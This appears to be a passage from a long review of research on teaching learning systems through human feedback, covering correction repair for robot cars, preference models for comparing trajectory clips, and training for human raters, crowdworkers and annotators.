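In the first study, this brought people's corrections 63% closer to the ideal on a held-out calibration drive. In *MIND MELD*, Schrum, Hedlund-Botti and colleagues (2022) then tested whether a car learned more from the repaired corrections. They fitted the network to 76 people and recruited another 42 to teach the car to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. Each of the 42 taught it, in random order, by driving it themselves, by correcting it, and by correcting it with MIND MELD repairing the corrections.

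For these new people, the repair brought corrections on the calibration drives 37.6% closer to the ideal. This figure somewhat overstates the benefit, because the same drives were used to determine their styles. The results on the new task are more convincing. Cars that learned from repaired corrections reached the goal 2.1 times as often as cars that learned from raw ones, and 2.6 times as often as cars that only copied people's driving. The repair helped more when people tended to correct later. Participants also rated teaching with MIND MELD as less work than ordinary correcting, although they were doing the same thing, perhaps because the car improved faster.

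The repair works only if each person's errors stay systematic. The participants were mostly students in their early twenties, and the researchers expect people's styles to change over a longer period.

A more basic limitation is that the system needs one right answer for each calibration drive. Schrum and colleagues point out that some drivers prefer a scenic route to a fast one. Suppose the owner of the delivery robot steers it well away from the lawn to protect the grass. If the ideal route is the shortest one, the network could treat this preference as a steering error and remove it.

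### Telling people how to correct better

The same estimate of a person's style can also be used to give them advice. In *Reciprocal MIND MELD* (Schrum, Hedlund-Botti and Gombolay, 2023), the robot identifies how a person's demonstrations fall short and tells them how to improve. An additional network estimates the person's style while they teach, without needing the ideal answers, so the robot can keep giving advice on tasks that nobody has solved in advance.

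*Data-Driven Personalization Techniques to Account for Heterogeneity in Human-Machine Interaction* (Schrum, 2023) describes three driving-simulator studies in which people received advice on their demonstrations. In the first, the advice was about turning the wheel too far or too little, and it depended on which quarter of the range a person fell into. The second study added advice about timing. Over the three studies, the advice improved both the steering and the timing of people's demonstrations (p < 0.001), and robots learned new tasks better as a result (p = 0.045). The result for the robots is only just below the usual threshold of 0.05, and a p-value doesn't show how large an improvement is.

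Repair and advice suit different situations. Repair requires nothing from the owner beyond the calibration drives and works immediately, but only for tasks similar to those drives. Advice takes effort to follow, and some people will ignore it. But if it works, the owner may also become better at teaching a robot that has no repair system. Advice can also improve feedback that contains too little information to repair, such as when an owner doesn't react to a mistake.

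Training people while the system also adjusts for their errors could cause trouble. Suppose the system has learned to subtract 10 degrees from an owner's corrections, and the owner then takes a course and starts turning the wheel the right amount. The system would reduce a correct turn of 20 degrees to 10. The better the training worked, the more harm the old adjustment would do, so the system would have to keep updating its estimate of how the owner steers.

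### What silence means

A company faces a similar choice when owners give no feedback. It can tell them how the robot will interpret silence, or let them behave naturally and work out the meaning afterwards. *Policy Shaping with Human Teachers* (Cederborg, Grover and colleagues, 2015) compared both options in an experiment where 26 volunteers judged recorded games of Pac-Man. After each move, they could press one key for a correct action and another for a bad one. On average, they pressed neither 30% of the time.

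The learner treated each judgement as evidence about whether the move was good, and assumed that people were right 70% of the time. A single "correct" gave a move a 70% chance of being good, and a second raised this to 0.7² / (0.7² + 0.3²), or about 84%. The learner combined these probabilities with its own experience over 1,000 practice games.

All participants first judged two videos with no instructions about silence. The researchers then told half that Pac-Man would take silence to mean it had made no mistake, and the other half that it would take silence to mean it could have done better. Next, both groups judged mirror images of the same two videos, so that they would assess the same moves without recognising them.

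| Feedback | Average score, one board | Average score, other board |
|---|---|---|
| None | 426 | 354 |
| Simulated teacher | 444 | 372 |
| People, no instructions about silence | 462 | 413 |
| People told that silence means "no mistake" | 447 | 371 |
| People told that silence means "could do better" | 459 | 410 |

Telling people that silence meant approval removed most or all of their advantage over the simulated teacher. Tiredness can't fully explain the drop, because the group told the opposite judged its videos at the same stage and did almost as well as before. More likely, people stopped marking reasonable moves as correct. The learner seems to have used only the key presses in this comparison, so it would have lost that information.

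The simulated teacher did worse than uninstructed people because it knew only one way to win and marked down moves that were part of other ways to win. A course that taught owners only one correct way to do a task could make them worse teachers for the same reason.

Cederborg and colleagues then changed how the learner interpreted silence. Treating silence as approval improved the scores, and worked better than treating it as criticism even for people who had been told that silence meant "could do better". This may depend on the recordings, which showed play much better than random, so even a teacher who approved of everything would be more useful than one who criticised everything. If a robot is still making mostly bad moves, treating silence as approval could reinforce its mistakes.

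The researchers suggest estimating what each teacher's silence means separately, since one person may stay quiet about acceptable moves and another about minor errors. Owners would then need no instructions about silence, but the robot would need enough feedback from each owner to work out what their silence means.

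## Experiments on training people to compare behaviour as the algorithm assumes

An algorithm that learns from comparisons may assume that people compare trips by adding up each one's gains and losses, or by judging which showed more sensible driving. If people compare trips differently, researchers can change the assumption to fit them or teach them to follow it. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried teaching people. The first version of their paper, from January 2025, reported three studies, and the 2026 version reports five.

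### Three ways to score a clip

The participants watched a delivery van on a grid. In a simplified version of the task, each move subtracts 1 point, a coin adds 1 and reaching the goal adds 50. Participants compared short clips, usually of three moves. The three preference models in the experiments use the Bradley-Terry formula and differ only in how they score a clip.

Let V\*(s) be the most points the van can expect to earn from position s onward, and Q\*(s, a) the most it can expect if it makes move a first. The scores are

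partial return = sum of the rewards during the clip

regret = sum over the clip's moves of V\*(s) − Q\*(s, a)

change in expected return = partial return + V\*(end) − V\*(start)

*Partial return* counts only the points from the clip itself. *Regret* adds up how much worse each decision was than the best available one, so the formula favours the clip with less regret. *Change in expected return* measures how much the van's expected total rose or fell over the clip, including the points already collected.

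Suppose the van starts ten moves from the goal, so the most it can score is 50 − 10 = 40 points. In one clip it drives three moves away from the goal and picks up two coins, each of which it can collect only once. In the other it drives three moves toward the goal and finds no coins.

| | Away, with two coins | Toward the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −3 + 2 = −1 | −3 |
| Most the van can still earn | 50 − 13 = 37 | 50 − 7 = 43 |
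| Change in expected return | −1 + 37 − 40 = −4 | −3 + 43 − 40 = 0 |
| Regret | 4 | 0 |

The partial return model predicts that people will choose the coins about 88% of the time, because that clip scores 2 points higher. The regret model predicts that they will choose the path toward the goal about 98% of the time, because its regret is 4 points lower.

Change in expected return gives the same 98%, because it equals regret with the sign reversed whenever each move has a predictable result. The two measures differ when results are random. Suppose the van is ten moves from the goal and enters a tunnel that loses it no points and comes out either four or 20 moves from the goal, with equal probability. Its expected return goes from 40 points to either 46 or 30, an average of 38, so entering was a mistake with a regret of 2. If the van happens to come out at the near end, its expected return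 has risen by 6. An ordinary move toward the goal scores 0 on both measures, so a clip of it ranks below the lucky clip by change in expected return and above it by regret.

### Fitting the model to people

Most systems that learn from comparisons assume partial return. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argued that this describes people badly. In their example, one car is speeding toward a brick wall but hasn't hit it yet, and another escapes a crash with a scrape. Partial return favours the first car, because the scrape loses points and the coming crash hasn't lost any yet. Most people would presumably favour the second. If the algorithm assumed regret instead, it could learn more from the choices people already make, with no need to train them.

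To compare the models, the researchers taught online workers the van's rewards and collected 1,812 comparisons from 50 of them. They measured each model's fit to these choices with the *cross-entropy loss*, which is the average of −ln(P), where P is the probability the model assigned to the choice the person made. If someone picks the path toward the goal in the example above, the regret model has a loss of 0.02 and the partial return model, which assigned that choice a 12% probability, has a loss of 2.13. A model that always assigns a probability of 50% has a loss of 0.69.

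On the workers' choices, the loss was 0.62 for partial return and 0.57 for regret. Giving every choice they made a probability of about 54% or 57%, respectively, would produce the same losses, so regret described the choices better but far from completely. When there were few comparisons, reward functions that the algorithm learned by assuming regret also led to near-optimal driving more often than those it learned by assuming partial return, but with several hundred comparisons, both always did.

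Knox and colleagues also proved that regret has an advantage even when people follow each model perfectly. Given unlimited comparisons based on regret, a learner can find a reward function that leads to the same best behaviour as the true one. Comparisons based on partial return don't guarantee this. Suppose the van can stay safe for 0 points or take a gamble with equal chances of losing 10 points and winning a prize. A person who judges by partial return and never makes mistakes prefers winning to safety and safety to losing, however large or small the prize is. The learner therefore can't tell whether the prize is 9 points, which makes the gamble a bad choice, or 11, which makes it a good one.

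Regret is harder to use, though. To calculate it, the algorithm needs to know the best behaviour under its current reward estimate, and that behaviour can change every time it revises the estimate. People also differ, and no simple formula will describe them all. The 2022 paper ends by suggesting that researchers could nudge people toward regret or another useful model. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues add that even a perfect description of how people choose might be a worse basis for learning than a simpler rule that people could adopt.

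### What the interventions changed

In every experiment, participants first learned the rewards and practised driving, so the researchers knew which reward function the participants were supposed to be using. The learning algorithm received only their choices. Some participants then got help to follow a target model, and a control group did not.

Besides measuring cross-entropy, the researchers counted how often people chose the clip that the target model scored higher, which doesn't depend on the Bradley-Terry formula. They also trained a learner on each group's choices and checked how often its score was at least 90% of the way from the score for random driving to the best possible score.

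| Intervention | Target model | Choices matching the target, control group | With the intervention | Learned driving, compared with control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Display the score | Partial return | 48.6% | 75.3% | Better |
| Display the score | Regret | 55.9% | 75.8% | Better |
| Training | Partial return | 53.7% | 75.5% | Worse |
| Training | Regret | 68.8% | 75.4% | Better |
| Training, then a new task | Partial return | 60.0% | 86.3% | Better |
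| Training, then a new task | Regret | 72.9% | 72.6% | Better |
| New question | Partial return | 54.8% | 65.2% | Better |
| New question | Regret | 69.9% | 68.7% | Better |
| New question, with tunnels | Change in expected return | 67.8% | 69.4% | Better |
| New question, with tunnels | Regret | 65.9% | 61.2% | Mixed |

The last column reports what the researchers concluded from graphs, without significance tests. They did test people's choices, but they treated every comparison as a separate observation, as Sun and colleagues seem to have done with rewards, so the p-values make the results look more certain than they are.

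### Displaying the score

In the first experiment, 39 people saw each clip's partial return while comparing clips, 43 saw its regret, and 42 saw neither. Although nobody told people to use the numbers, seeing either one brought their choices closer to the model based on that number (p < 0.01).

A company couldn't do this for a real task, because it would already have to know the reward function. The researchers present the experiment as a proof of concept that tests whether people's comparisons can be influenced at all.

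The size of the effect is uncertain because the groups also compared different clips. Pairs in which one clip ended early, at the goal or at a dangerous square, made up 46% of the comparisons in the partial return group and 41% in the regret group, but only 21% in the control group. Such pairs are especially useful to a learner that assumes partial return, so the clips, rather than the display, could explain part of the partial return group's better result.

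### Teaching people to calculate it

The training experiment comes closer to what a company could do. Each of its three groups had ten people, who each compared 50 pairs, and all the groups saw the same 500 pairs. People in the partial return group learned to calculate the "score so far" and practised on three clips. They then compared six pairs without guidance, read the rule and a worked example, and compared six more with feedback on every answer. Next they learned what to avoid, such as choosing a path because the van might do better later, and compared six final practice pairs. All the practice used other maps.

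The regret group learned to work out the "biggest possible final score" by adding the score so far to the most the van could still earn. This shortcut left out the value of the starting position, which cancelled out because both clips in a pair began at the same place.

Both courses made people's choices fit the target model better than the control group's did (p < 0.01). The increase was much smaller for regret, because the control group already chose the clip with less regret 69% of the time.

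However, the trained groups also answered a different question from the control group. The control group was asked "Which path do you prefer?", while the partial return group was asked "which path has the highest score so far?" and the regret group had to pick the path with the highest "biggest possible final score". The control group had also learned what "score so far" meant, and could probably have answered the partial return group's question without that group's training. A fourth group given a new question but no training would have shown how much the training added.

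The researchers also removed people who misunderstood the task and recruited replacements. They removed a much smaller share of the regret group (one of 11 people) than of the control and partial return groups (nine of 19 in each). The regret course may have helped people understand the task, but with so few participants the difference could also be due to chance.

### Why closer conformance produced worse driving

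The learner did comparatively poorly with choices from people trained on partial return, although those choices matched its assumption better than the control group's did. According to an appendix to the paper, the reason is a gap in what such comparisons can teach the learner.

Suppose the learner mistakenly adds 2 points to the reward for every move, so that a move earns 1 point when it should cost 1. Every three-move clip then gains 6 points. The differences between these clips and the predicted choices stay the same, so comparing them can't reveal the mistake. But a van that earns a point for every move scores highest by driving around forever without reaching the goal. A clip that ends after one move gains only 2 points, so comparing it with a three-move clip can reveal the mistake.

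The researchers had deliberately included pairs of this kind in the display experiment. For the training experiment, they mostly used random moves to imitate ordinary data collection, and only 72 of the 500 pairs had one clip that ended early. To test the explanation, they added 50 pairs in which one clip reached the goal early and the other didn't end, and had a program label them by their true partial return. The learner that assumed partial return then did better with every group's choices, while the learner that assumed regret did about as well as before. The missing pairs explain at least part of the problem, though 50 error-free labels might have helped for other reasons as well.

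Oddly, the learner that assumed partial return did well with choices from people trained on regret. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) offers a likely explanation. In the example of the two coins, people who judge by regret choose the path toward the goal 98% of the time. A learner that assumes partial return infers that this path earned 4 points more. It gives each move toward the goal 0 points, each move away −2, and each move away that collects a coin −1. These scores are easier to learn from than the true rewards because each one already includes the move's later consequences.

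The 2023 paper proves that a learner with exact scores of this kind still finds the best behaviour, but estimated scores are less safe. If the scores around some loop add up to more than zero, the van will circle forever, like the virtual dogs that earned praise for pacing up and down the path. If every loop loses points, the van will head for an ending even in tasks where it should keep going. In 1,080 simulated runs, treating the estimates as rewards changed performance 75 times, and whether the best loop's total was positive or negative correctly predicted the direction of 73 of those changes.

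Training people to follow partial return removes this accidental help. A company whose learner assumes partial return might therefore get better results from people who judge by regret, unless it also chooses clips that determine the missing constant. Conformance helps only if the assumed model and the available clips can together identify the right behaviour. The paper's conclusion says that all the training produced better reward functions, but its summary of results marks this case as a failure.

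### Carrying the training to a new task

In a follow-up, 30 new people took the same courses or the control version with the delivery van and then compared clips of a spaceship trying to reach Earth. The rewards were different. For example, the spaceship lost 5 points for an ordinary move and 15 for crossing an asteroid field.

Partial return training carried over, and people's choices fitted that model much better than the control group's did (p < 0.01). Regret training made no difference. The researchers suspect that people were tired after learning a difficult calculation and then a second set of rules. On seven-point scales, the regret group found it harder to focus than the partial return group did (2.4 compared with 1.2, where 7 is "very difficult") and rated their ability to calculate the score lower (4.6 compared with 6.0). The control group's choices also already matched regret 73%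 of the time, which left less room for training to improve the match.

The learner nevertheless drove better with the regret group's choices than with the control group's. The training hadn't made those choices conform any better, so something else must have caused the improvement, possibly chance.

The question may again explain some of the partial return result. People in that group only had to remember what "score so far" meant and add up a new list of costs. This is a simple kind of transfer, and everyone did it in the same session as the course. None of the experiments tested whether people still compared clips as they had been taught after a break.

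Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest teaching people to judge regret by intuition instead of arithmetic. This seems promising, because untrained people already do something similar without effort.

### Changing only the question

Rewording a question takes almost no effort, so the researchers also tested rewording alone, with nine people per group. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved choices toward partial return (p < 0.05). Asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" had no clear effect on how well choices fitted regret (p = 0.685). The learner reached near-optimal driving more often when it learned from either group's choices than from the control group's.

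The shift toward partial return was 10 percentage points, about half the 22-point shift in the training experiment. The course may have had a larger effect than the wording, but the two experiments used different wording and few people. The researchers also excluded 33 of the 60 people they recruited for the question experiment, so its results describe people who understood the task unusually well.

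The last experiment added tunnels that moved the van to a random exit, with ten people per group. To encourage people to judge by change in expected return, the researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" To encourage them to judge by regret, they again asked about decision-making. Neither question significantly improved the fit with the measure it was meant to encourage, but the "start with" question improved the fit with regret. One unexpected result among several tests is weak evidence, but it shows why a company should test the wording of its questions before relying on it.

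Even if wording can steer people towards one kind of comparison, neither kind is complete. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out that comparing by partial return shows that winning a lottery is better than losing it, while comparing by regret shows that buying a ticket is a bad decision. They propose collecting both kinds and telling the learner which kind each comparison is.

### Whether only the expression changes

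The researchers say their methods change how people express their preferences without changing the underlying reward function. This matters because a company that changed what its customers wanted, and then built a robot to match, would not have learned their wishes any better.

The design only partly supports the claim. Everyone had learned the same rewards and been told to maximise the van's score, so the experiments assigned people a reward function but didn't measure whether it stayed the same. Letting people drive again after the comparisons would have been a simple check, because anyone who had come to value immediate points more would have made detours for coins.

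People's comments suggest that many followed a rule they didn't fully accept. When the researchers asked how often they agreed that the path the rule favoured was better, the average was 4.2 out of 7 after partial return training and 6.3 after regret training. People who disagree with a rule but apply it anyway have probably kept their own view, as the researchers intended. But they are then reporting the result of a calculation, so the learner gets their real preferences only if the calculation includes everything they care about.

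It does for the van, because the points define what is good. The owner of the delivery robot has no list of points. If a trip ends with the robot stuck beside a busy road, the owner may dislike it for where it ends. An owner trained to judge only what happens during the clip would leave out that objection, and the learner would need other clips that show what happens next to discover it.

The training could also have taught people more about the rewards. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that better understanding should have made a group's choices fit every model better, but each group's choices fitted its own target model best. The researchers accept that understanding could still explain a small part of the effect, though not all of it, because choices from people trained on regret also fitted partial return better than the control group's did.

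An intervention could also change people's beliefs without changing their values or the way they express them. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) proposes that comparisons depend on how capable people think the learner is. This makes sense if people consider what will happen after the clip. For example, a van that stops next to a hazard is in a good position only if it drives well. Telling people truthfully how well the learner drives would improve their judgement, but exaggerating its ability in order to get convenient answers would be manipulation.

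People's beliefs are also a problem for the regret model, which assumes that they expect the best possible driving after the clip ends. In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, Marklund and Van Roy (2024) return to fitting the model to people. They score a clip by its partial return plus the return the person expects afterward, and show that a learner can infer the person's goals even if those expectations are wrong. People wouldn't need a course to correct their beliefs about such a learner's abilities.

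### Single answers and longer conversations

In most comparisons of language-model output, annotators compare two answers to the same request. If nothing follows the answer, there are no later outcomes to value, so the preference models all produce the same ranking. Training annotators to follow one model rather than another would then have no benefit.

The models predict different choices when a conversation continues. Suppose someone asks a chatbot to plan a holiday and doesn't mention a budget. A plan based on a guess might be worth 3 points now, with 1 more point to gain later. Asking about the budget might be worth nothing now but lead to a plan worth 6. An annotator who judges by partial return would choose the guess about 95% of the time. One who judges by change in expected return compares 4 points for the guess with 6 for the question, and would choose the question about 88% of the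 time.

In the 2023 paper, Knox and colleagues note that developers of systems such as ChatGPT learned a score for each reply and then trained the model as if every reply were a separate decision. This is hard to justify if the score is a reward, because rewards should add up over a conversation. It makes sense if annotators judge by regret, since the score would already include a reply's effect on the rest of the conversation. The code is the same in both cases, so whether the method is justified depends on how annotators judged the replies. A guideline telling them to ignore later turns could make the chatbot worse at asking useful questions.

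Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues expect their methods to be most useful for training language models on longer tasks, but none of their experiments involved text. A training course would be harder to design for text, because no one can calculate the "score so far" of a conversation or mark practice answers against a known reward function. Rewording the question would still be easy, but it had small and unreliable effects on people comparing van routes. Judging by regret also requires annotators to recognise a good decision, as Knox and colleagues acknowledged in 2022. Someone who doesn't know the subject may be unable to tell whether a reply has brought the user closer to a solution.

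## Experiments on training annotators and raters

People who compared clips of the delivery van could learn a formula because the researchers had given every move a score. Annotators who judge photographs, essays or chatbot answers usually have only a description of good work to go by. Managers who rate their staff have the same problem, and psychologists were testing training courses for these managers decades before anyone trained a language model on human ratings.

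### Two courses for workplace raters

Raters filling in an appraisal form typically score an employee on several dimensions of a job, such as resolving conflict. Some untrained raters are lenient and score nearly everyone too high. Others judge each person against the last one they rated, which is the contrast effect described earlier. Raters can also show *halo*, where their general impression of someone affects every score, so that a charming employee gets high marks for punctuality too.

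*Rater-error training* teaches people to recognise these biases. The trainer defines each one, shows what it looks like in a set of scores and discusses how to avoid it. *Frame-of-reference training* gives everyone the same standards instead. The trainer explains each dimension and describes behaviour that counts as poor, average or good. People then rate a sample performance, compare their scores with those of experts and hear the reasons for any differences.

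*Teaching raters to see*, an article about assessment in the health professions, divides rating into three steps, which are recognising relevant behaviour, interpreting it against the standards and turning that interpretation into a score. Frame-of-reference training gives raters practice in the second and third steps, while rater-error training mostly concerns the pattern of the resulting scores.

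Researchers often express the effect of a training course as *d*, the difference between the average scores of trained and untrained raters divided by the standard deviation. *Rater training for performance appraisal* (Woehr and Huffcutt, 1994) pooled earlier experiments on frame-of-reference training and found a d of 0.83 for accuracy. *Rater training revisited* (Roch, Woehr and colleagues, 2012) included more than four times as many studies and found a d of 0.50. If accuracy follows a bell curve, the average trained rater is more accurate than about 80% of untrained raters by the first estimate and about 69% by the second.

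*Does effectiveness in performance appraisal improve with rater training?* (Rosales Sánchez, Díaz-Cabrera and Hernández-Fernaud, 2019) compares the two figures and repeats Roch and colleagues' suggestion that the figures differ because of the number and size of the studies and how each study measured accuracy. The later figure is probably the better guide because it is based on far more evidence.

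Even that figure may include some benefit that comes from practice rather than from shared standards. *Rater training* (*International Journal of Selection and Assessment*) criticises earlier studies for using weak control groups, which make any course look effective. With a stricter control group, it reports that repeated practice at rating improved accuracy.

### Fewer visible errors, but not better ratings

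Error training assumes that ratings with fewer visible biases are more accurate. *A Comparison of Two Rater Training Programs* (Pulakos, 1983) tested this with 108 students, randomly assigned to four groups of 27. The students watched videos in which actors played managers dealing with a difficult employee, and rated each manager on five seven-point scales. Fourteen experts had studied the scripts and rated the same videos, and their average ratings served as the correct scores.

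One group took a course on rating errors. Another took what Pulakos called accuracy training, which followed the frame-of-reference approach. A third took a course that combined the two, and a fourth had no training. All three courses lasted an hour and a half and used the same two practice videos, so they differed mainly in what the trainer talked about. Everyone then rated six other managers.

| Training | Average distance from the correct score | Correlation with the correct scores | Average leniency |
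|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.33 points | 0.68 | +0.27 points |
| Rating errors | 1.22 points | 0.77 | +0.38 points |
| Accuracy | 0.92 points | 0.84 | −0.01 points |
| Both | 1.06 points | 0.77 | −0.03 points |

(Pulakos averaged the correlations on a transformed scale, and the table converts them back.)

The course on errors reduced halo, in that people who took it varied their scores more from one dimension to the next. But it didn't reduce leniency, although the trainer had warned about it, and it didn't bring the scores significantly closer to the correct ones. Accuracy training, which didn't focus on errors, reduced leniency and brought the scores significantly closer to the correct ones.

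Error training looks better on the correlations, where it significantly outperformed no training. Correlation is what matters for some learning algorithms. If an algorithm only uses ratings to work out which of two trips is better, a person who scores every trip half a point too high does no harm, because the extra half point cancels out.

Adding error training to accuracy training made the correlations significantly worse. The combined course covered more material in the same time, which may have been too much. But several students who took it told Pulakos that they had spread out their scores to avoid errors, even though they would have preferred to give some managers similar scores throughout.

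That could backfire. Suppose a trip by the delivery robot deserves 6 for speed, 6 for protecting the lawn and 5 for care of the parcel. An owner who gives it 6 for everything shows halo, but is only a third of a point off on average. If the owner has learned to distrust uniform scores and gives 7, 5 and 3, the halo is gone but the average error is four times as large. A good trip is often good in several ways, so some similarity between the scores is correct.

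Other studies also found little link between rating errors and accuracy. *Format and Training Effects on Rating Accuracy and Rater Errors* (Borman, 1979) adapted a course that had previously reduced rating errors, and found that it again reduced halo but didn't improve accuracy. *Rater Errors and Rating Accuracy* (1989) combined ten studies with 1,096 people and found an average correlation of 0.05 between measures of rating errors and measures of accuracy. Error measures are appealing because a company can calculate most of them without knowing the right answers, as it can with agreement between annotators, but they barely predict who rates well.

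Pulakos explains the success of accuracy training through research on attention and memory. In one experiment the thesis describes, graduate students read a file about a fictional student. Those studying English remembered more about the student's languages and writing skills, while those studying psychology remembered more about research experience and mathematics. People notice and remember what fits the categories they already use, so training that teaches the right categories can improve what they notice as well as how they score it.

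The categories have to be concrete, though. Accuracy training helped on only three of the five scales. Pulakos suspects that those scales described behaviour more clearly, such as a manager setting specific dates to discuss an employee's progress. Training didn't help on the scale for building rapport, which referred to a warm and supportive manner. A robot company could probably train people to apply "keeps its wheels off the grass" more easily than "drives considerately".

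Students rated the managers immediately after the course, so this experiment didn't test retention. Rosales Sánchez and colleagues followed up after a month, with 85 students and, in a second study, 42 employees. Participants rated an office worker in a video. Those who took a course combining several kinds of training, including error and frame-of-reference training, came closest to the experts' ratings of how well the worker did the job. The combined course made only the employees more accurate at rating how helpful the worker was to colleagues. The student groups had just 15 to 19 people each, and they may have differed from the start because students chose sessions by when they were free.

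The researchers also tested how well people could recall events in a short film. Scores improved with each test regardless of training, probably because people had seen the film before. Without the untrained control group, the courses would have seemed to cause this improvement.

### Feedback for online workers

A workshop with a trainer makes little sense for an online worker who may stay for half an hour. *Shepherding the Crowd Yields Better Work* (Dow, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2012) tested a cheaper form of training, in which workers got feedback while they worked. Each worker wrote reviews of six products they owned, which is closer to writing model answers for a chatbot to imitate than to labelling.

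All the workers began with instructions, including examples of good and poor reviews. One group then wrote the six reviews without feedback. A second group assessed each of its own reviews against a checklist after writing it, answering questions such as whether the review compared the product to others. A third group got assessments from an expert, who used the same checklist and could add comments. The expert assessed each review while the worker was writing the next one, so that the workers would not have to wait.

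The expert rated every review from 1 to 9 without knowing which group it came from.

| Feedback | Workers analysed | Average rating | Change from one review to the next |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49 of 67 | 5.69 | −0.03 |
| Self-assessment | 20 of 67 | 6.35 | +0.25 |
| Expert assessment | 36 of 73 | 6.01 | +0.10 |

Self-assessment seems to have worked at least as well as feedback from an expert, who spent about 60 hours on the task. Workers weren't good judges of their own reviews, which they rated 1.8 points higher than the expert did, so the benefit probably came from being reminded of the criteria. The expert's standards may also have been hard to learn. A copy editor hired by Dow and colleagues to rate some of the reviews agreed only moderately with the expert.

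However, the second column of the table is a reason to doubt the third. Many workers who had to assess themselves dropped out or took breaks that excluded them from the analysis, and those who remained may have been more diligent to begin with. Dow and colleagues acknowledge that feedback may have driven away poor workers as well as teaching the others. The difference between the groups was also only borderline significant. The paper gives its p-value as below 0.05, but the test statistic it reports corresponds to 0.053.

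The last column is better evidence of learning because it measures change in the same workers over several reviews. The improvement was clear for self-assessment (p = 0.001) but uncertain for expert assessment (p = 0.08). Workers received feedback until the end, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would have kept writing better reviews without it. Other online workers' ratings of the reviews did not differ significantly between the groups.

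A checklist may not be enough for harder tasks. In *Toward a Learning Science for Complex Crowdsourcing Tasks*, Doroudi, Kamar and colleagues (2016) trained online workers to answer difficult questions by searching the web, a task with many possible strategies in which workers have to discover a good one. Of the five forms of training they compared, expert examples did best on nearly every measure. An example can show novices a strategy they would not have thought of, while a checklist can only help them judge what they have already done.

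### An algorithm that teaches the annotator

An algorithm, rather than a human trainer, could choose what annotators practise on. This is machine teaching with the roles reversed. The computer has the correct labels for a set of photographs and picks the photographs that will best teach a person to label the rest.

The best examples for teaching a machine can be a poor choice for teaching people. The best examples for showing the robot where the paving ends on the ten-metre strip were the last point of paving and the first point of grass. *Teaching Classification Boundaries to Humans* (Basu and Christensen, 2013) tried the same idea on people learning which computer-drawn mushrooms were poisonous. In a pilot with 13 people, participants classified 53.6% correctly after learning from the mushrooms closest to the boundary, hardly better than guessing, and 71.7% after learning from random ones.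 They also complained that the borderline examples were frustrating and confusing.

Patil, Zhu and colleagues (2014), in *Optimal Teaching for Limited-Capacity Human Learners*, offer an explanation based on memory. In their model, a person who has to classify a horizontal line as long or short compares it with the lines they remember. Each category gets a score

S = b + sum over its remembered lines of e^(−c × difference in length)

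and the person answers "long" with probability

P(long) = S_long^γ / (S_long^γ + S_short^γ)

The constant b represents irrelevant memories, and c determines how quickly similarity falls as the difference in length grows. The exponent γ represents memory capacity. When γ is low, a person recalls only a few lines, more or less at random, and some may come from the wrong category. When γ is very high, even a small difference between the two scores determines the answer.

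Patil and colleagues fitted the model to people's choices in an earlier experiment and got b = 5.07, c = 2.96 and γ = 4.80. Suppose lengths run from 0 to 1, the boundary between short and long is 0.5, and a person has practiced on ten short lines of length 0.435 and ten long ones of length 0.565. For a new line of length 0.75, the scores are 10.8 for "long" and 9.0 for "short", so the person is right about 71% of the time. If the practice lines had lengths of 0.2 and 0.8 instead, the scores would be 13.7 and 7.0, and the person would be right about 96% of the time. A learner with ten times the capacity would be right more than 99.9% of the time with either set of practice lines.

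The researchers then used an algorithm to search for the 20 practice lines that would minimise each kind of learner's errors. For the learner with limited memory, the result was two clusters far from the boundary. For the other learner, several arrangements were equally good, including two clusters close to the boundary and lines spread evenly on both sides of it.

They tested these arrangements on 600 online workers, who practised on 20 lines with feedback after each answer and then classified 60 lines without feedback. Compared with people who had practised on random lines, those who had practised on the far clusters or the evenly spread lines did significantly better, and those who had practised on the near clusters did worse. Eyesight can't explain this, because 97% of participants could tell which of two near-boundary lines was longer when shown them side by side.

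The experiment shows that people learn well from clear examples, but not that the algorithm's choice for a limited memory was the best one, because the far clusters and the evenly spread lines produced similar results. The random set also differed from the others in both its choice of lines and its labels. Its lines near the boundary sometimes had the less likely label, as in real data, while the other sets had only clean labels. Part of the benefit of the chosen examples may have come from removing these confusing labels.

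Clear examples alone may not prepare annotators for difficult cases, so in their main experiment Basu and Christensen tried moving gradually from easy mushrooms to hard ones. They also tried a coloured marker that showed how difficult each mushroom was, and a *coverage model*, which estimates what kinds of mushrooms a person has mastered and picks examples of the other kinds. Each of the 54 participants learned one rule from 30 random mushrooms and another from 30 mushrooms presented with some of these aids.

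| Aids | People | Change in accuracy compared with random examples | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty marker | 13 | −9 points | 0.12 |
| Coverage model | 14 | −5 points | 0.43 |
| Marker and easy-to-hard order | 16 | +8 points | 0.08 |
| All three | 11 | +12 points | 0.007 |

The coverage model didn't help by itself, probably because it tended to pick the mushrooms people hadn't mastered, which were the hardest ones. Combined with an easy-to-hard order, it could direct people to their weak spots without overwhelming them. With all three aids, accuracy rose from 61% to 73%. Only 11 people used this combination, but the result would remain significant after a strict correction for the four comparisons. The labelled mushrooms stayed on the screen during the test, though, so people could look up similar examples instead of relying on memory.

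An algorithm can also adapt its teaching to each person's mistakes. *Becoming the Expert* (2015) describes a system that taught online workers to identify Chinese characters, butterflies, sea creatures and leaves. It shows an image, asks for the label, and reveals the right answer. It uses each response to update its predictions of how the person would label all the other images, on the assumption that people give similar images similar labels. It then picks the image that would most reduce the person's predicted errors on the remaining images if they labeled it correctly.

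After 9 to 15 practice images, depending on the number of categories, people labelled 73% of new images correctly. With random practice images, they got 67% right (p = 0.014), and with an order chosen in advance, which ignored their answers, they got 64%. *Becoming the Expert* reports that an earlier method by Singla and colleagues, which also fixed its images in advance, taught people better than random images did, but on tasks with only two categories. Fixed sets may therefore be good enough for simple distinctions.

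Showing only the most typical image of each category gave the worst result, 58%. People seemed to do well during practice because the same images were repeated, but then failed to recognise less typical ones. The case for clear examples is therefore weaker for butterflies, which can differ in many ways within a species, than for lines of similar length, which differ in only one.

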